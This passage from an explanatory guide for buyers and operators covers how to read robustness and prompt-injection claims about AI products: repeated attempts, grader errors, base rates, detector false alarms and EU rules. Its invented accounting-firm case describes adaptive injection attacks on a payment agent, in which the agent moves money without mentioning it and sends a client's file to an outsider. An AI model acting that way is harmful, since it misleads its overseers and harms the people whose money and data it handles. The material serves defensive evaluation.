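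A ranking can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was less successful on the first try had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. An operator should ask for success rates at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100.

The attack success rate also depends on how a study combines repeated attempts. Most studies count a case as broken if any attempt succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if every attempt does. With ten independent attempts that each have a 50% chance of success, the expected rate is 99.9% under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The second rule is useful for studying how reliable an attack is, but an operator should nearly always use the first because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

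### Errors in graders and labels

Researchers usually let a language model or a trained classifier decide whether an attack succeeded. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate r is

$$r = t\,a + f\,(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it counts 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed attacks (f) as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The operator therefore needs both error rates for each product, not just the grader's overall accuracy.

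A grader's small error rates matter most when successful attacks are rare. If 0.5% of attacks truly succeed, a grader that catches 90% of the successes and mislabels 2% of the failed attacks as successes will report a success rate of 2.4%, and about four fifths of the successes it reports will be mistakes. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the grader mislabels 1% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, a model that resists every attack will appear to have failed in 63% of cases after 100 attempts at each.

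*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this when it checked automatic graders against more than 6,000 human labels. In one comparison, an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request seemed the most successful, but it became the least successful after correction for the grader's mistakes. Overall, the four graders did only slightly better than chance. That result probably exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only responses that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals.

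A grader can also miss successful attacks, which is the more dangerous error when a vendor reports a low success rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested graders on 596 human-labelled responses. Three general-purpose language models recognised between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, while a dedicated classifier recognised 97%. If a grader finds only 6% of successful attacks, and 90% of the successes it reports are real, a reported rate of 1% means a true rate of 15%. Both papers recommend correcting success rates for false successes. That correction alone can only lower the rate, so an operator also has to correct for missed successes.

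If the system is an agent, a program can often grade an attack by checking what happened, such as whether money left a simulated account. Otherwise, people should read every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures. If they find no real successes in a sample of 300 reported failures, the grader has probably missed a success in fewer than 1% of all reported failures.

Test cases may be mislabeled. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. One was clearly a request for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A model would have received a worse safety score for helpfully answering the harmless ones.

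Wrong labels distort false-alarm rates too. Suppose a test uses 100,000 real emails labelled "clean", of which 100 are undetected attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless emails will raise about 190 alarms, 90 of them for real attacks. The tester will count all 190 as false and report a false-alarm rate of 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. People should look at the alarms before counting them as mistakes.

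### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service processes 10 million items a day, 100 of which are attacks. Its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. Each day it catches 90 attacks, misses ten, and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If checking an alarm takes a minute, the service needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

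If π is the base rate, c the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless items flagged, the share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A balanced test set, with as many attacks as harmless items, hides the problem because it sets π to 50%. The filter is the same in every row of this table:

| Setting | Attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
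|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 1,000 of 2,000 | 900 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Quiet day | 10 of 10 million | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Ordinary day | 100 of 10 million | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Large campaign | 10,000 of 10 million | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |

For half the alarms on an ordinary day to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 110,000 harmless items. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 330,000 harmless items without a false alarm, but the balanced test has 1,000.

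Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless item, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one when attacks made up 2% of cases, a far higher share than most services would see.

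Because operators seldom know the base rate of attacks, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible rates. It also suggests checking only at important moments, such as before a large transfer, when attacks are more common and a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack.

False-alarm rates also depend on what the harmless items look like. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a prompt-injection detector that scored an F1 of 98.8 out of 100 on ordinary test data but blocked 31% of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. Adding 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data cut false alarms on similar artificial prompts from 48% to 0.1%, but left the rate on the public prompts at 31%. The public prompts are a stress test, so an ordinary service would see a lower rate, though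 a security company might not.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found the same dependence for attacks. Liu set 15 detectors to flag 1% of harmless items and ran them on several benchmarks. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. At its default setting, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including a message confirming a password change. These false alarms would have blocked 60% of the tasks, because a single one can stop a task with several steps.

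Adding detectors can add false alarms. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports false-alarm rates of 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7% for four detectors on 1,000 workplace emails. A product that blocks an email if any of the four detectors flags it could have a false-alarm rate as high as 14.7%, the sum of the four rates.

### An invented vendor claim, from wording to decision

In this invented example, an accounting firm wants an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. A vendor advertises one that is "adversarially trained to stop 99.7% of prompt injections".

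The firm asks for details and learns that the vendor ran 1,000 static attacks with no filter, using 50 wordings for each of 20 tasks and trying each wording once. Three attacks succeeded, all on the only task that involved a payment, so the failure rate for payments was 3 in 50, or 6%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, even if the 50 wordings were independent.

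The vendor's threat model assumed an attacker who can't practise, but anyone can buy a subscription to the same product, try out attacks in private, and email the firm an invoice. The advertised 99.7% applies to a weaker attacker than the one the firm faces.

The vendor gives the firm access to the same model without adversarial training, as a baseline. The baseline stopped 97.9% of the same attacks, so the training cut successful attacks from 21 to 3. On 200 ordinary tasks, the trained agent completes 172 and the baseline 180. That is a drop of four percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a ten-point loss to a two-point gain.

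**New attacks, reported by class.** The firm hires testers to make up to 100 adaptive attempts on each of 60 cases, using simulated accounts. The agent fails in 8 of the 20 payment cases and 1 of the 40 others. Half of the payment cases use scanned invoices, which the vendor had left out of training. The agent fails in 6 of those 10 cases and in 2 of the 10 that use ordinary text. This gap could be due to chance. If scans made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 17% of the time.

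**Labels and grader.** The vendor's automatic grader reads the agent's final reply and counts seven successful attacks. The simulated accounts show nine, because in two cases the agent moved money without mentioning it. The firm switches to the account records and asks the vendor to regrade the original 1,000 attacks, since the grader may have missed successes there too.

**The whole system.** The firm adds a rule that an employee must confirm any new bank account by phone, and the testers, who know the rule, try again. One of the 20 payment attacks still works, by raising the amount of a payment to an existing supplier. The vendor's filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the firm's 20,000 daily emails, or about 20 a day. Nearly all of its alarms will be false, but there are few enough for one person to check.

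| | Vendor's static test | Adaptive test, model alone | Adaptive test, phone rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tasks | 3 of 50 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Other tasks | 0 of 950 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

The firm buys the agent but only lets it prepare payments, and an employee approves each one. One remaining failure in 20 is too many when a single invoice can be worth more than a year's subscription, and the true failure rate could be as high as 25%. In the other failed case, the agent sent a client's file to an outsider, so the firm also blocks it from emailing people outside the company. The contract requires the vendor to announce new model versions, and the firm will repeat the tests with new attacks before it accepts one.

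The phone rule and the permission limits protected this firm more than the choice of model did. A firm that only wanted newsletter summaries could have stopped after the static test, since a successful attack would do it little harm.

### What standards and the law ask for

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) is voluntary guidance that provides common terms for attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities, and reviews defences and their limits. An operator can use it as a checklist when writing a threat model, but it sets no pass mark, and the operator has to choose the attacks and the number of attempts.

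ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods, which produce proofs like those for certified robustness. The operator still has to decide which property to prove, for what range of inputs, and what result is good enough.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its robustness requirements are general. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article does not specify an attack, an attack budget or a maximum failure rate. It requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement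 methods.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives the new dates. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Most malware filters and email assistants are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 will not cover them.

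A technical standard may eventually make "appropriate" more specific. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to support the article's cybersecurity requirements. It has clauses on adversarial testing, the attacker's assumed knowledge, the events that should trigger a new test, and acceptance criteria. But it lets a provider substitute another measure for a technique that isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider documents the justification. An operator will still have to read that justification and judge whether the substitute is good enough.

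### What a buyer can do without access to the model

Even before Article 13 of the AI Act applies, buyers can use it as a list of what they should ask for. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels. A buyer of any AI product can request the same information, along with the number of attempts, the results for each class and the grader's error rates. A vendor that has done the tests should be able to answer within days.

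With the vendor's agreement, the buyer can also test the product through an ordinary account filled with invented data. Testers without access to the model's weights or private reasoning are weaker attackers than those who have it, so their failed attacks are only modest evidence of robustness. If the vendor offers no baseline model, the buyer can run the same cases on a competitor's product. This helps the buyer choose between the two, but it can't show what adversarial training contributed.

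False alarms are easier to measure from outside. Liu obtained harmless test material by running a benchmark's correct tool calls without any attack and recording the outputs. A buyer can do the same with its own tools and test data, then count how many tasks the filter would interrupt. In Liu's tests, detectors ranked fairly similarly on false alarms across two agent benchmarks, but not on catching attacks. Such a trial is therefore likely to predict false alarms better than it predicts missed attacks.

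Vendors of online products can update a model without telling anyone. A buyer can keep 50 private attack cases that the product has always resisted and rerun them every week. If an update raises the failure rate on such attacks to 10%, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of the 50 will fail. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is 64%, so small regressions may take several weeks to show up. The cases have to stay private so the vendor can't train on them.

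The most reliable option, which needs no cooperation from the vendor, is to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit what the product can do. For instance, the buyer can give an agent read-only access to the mailbox or cap the amount it can pay in a day. If the worst outcome within those limits is still unacceptable and the vendor won't allow any testing, the buyer should not use the product for that task.
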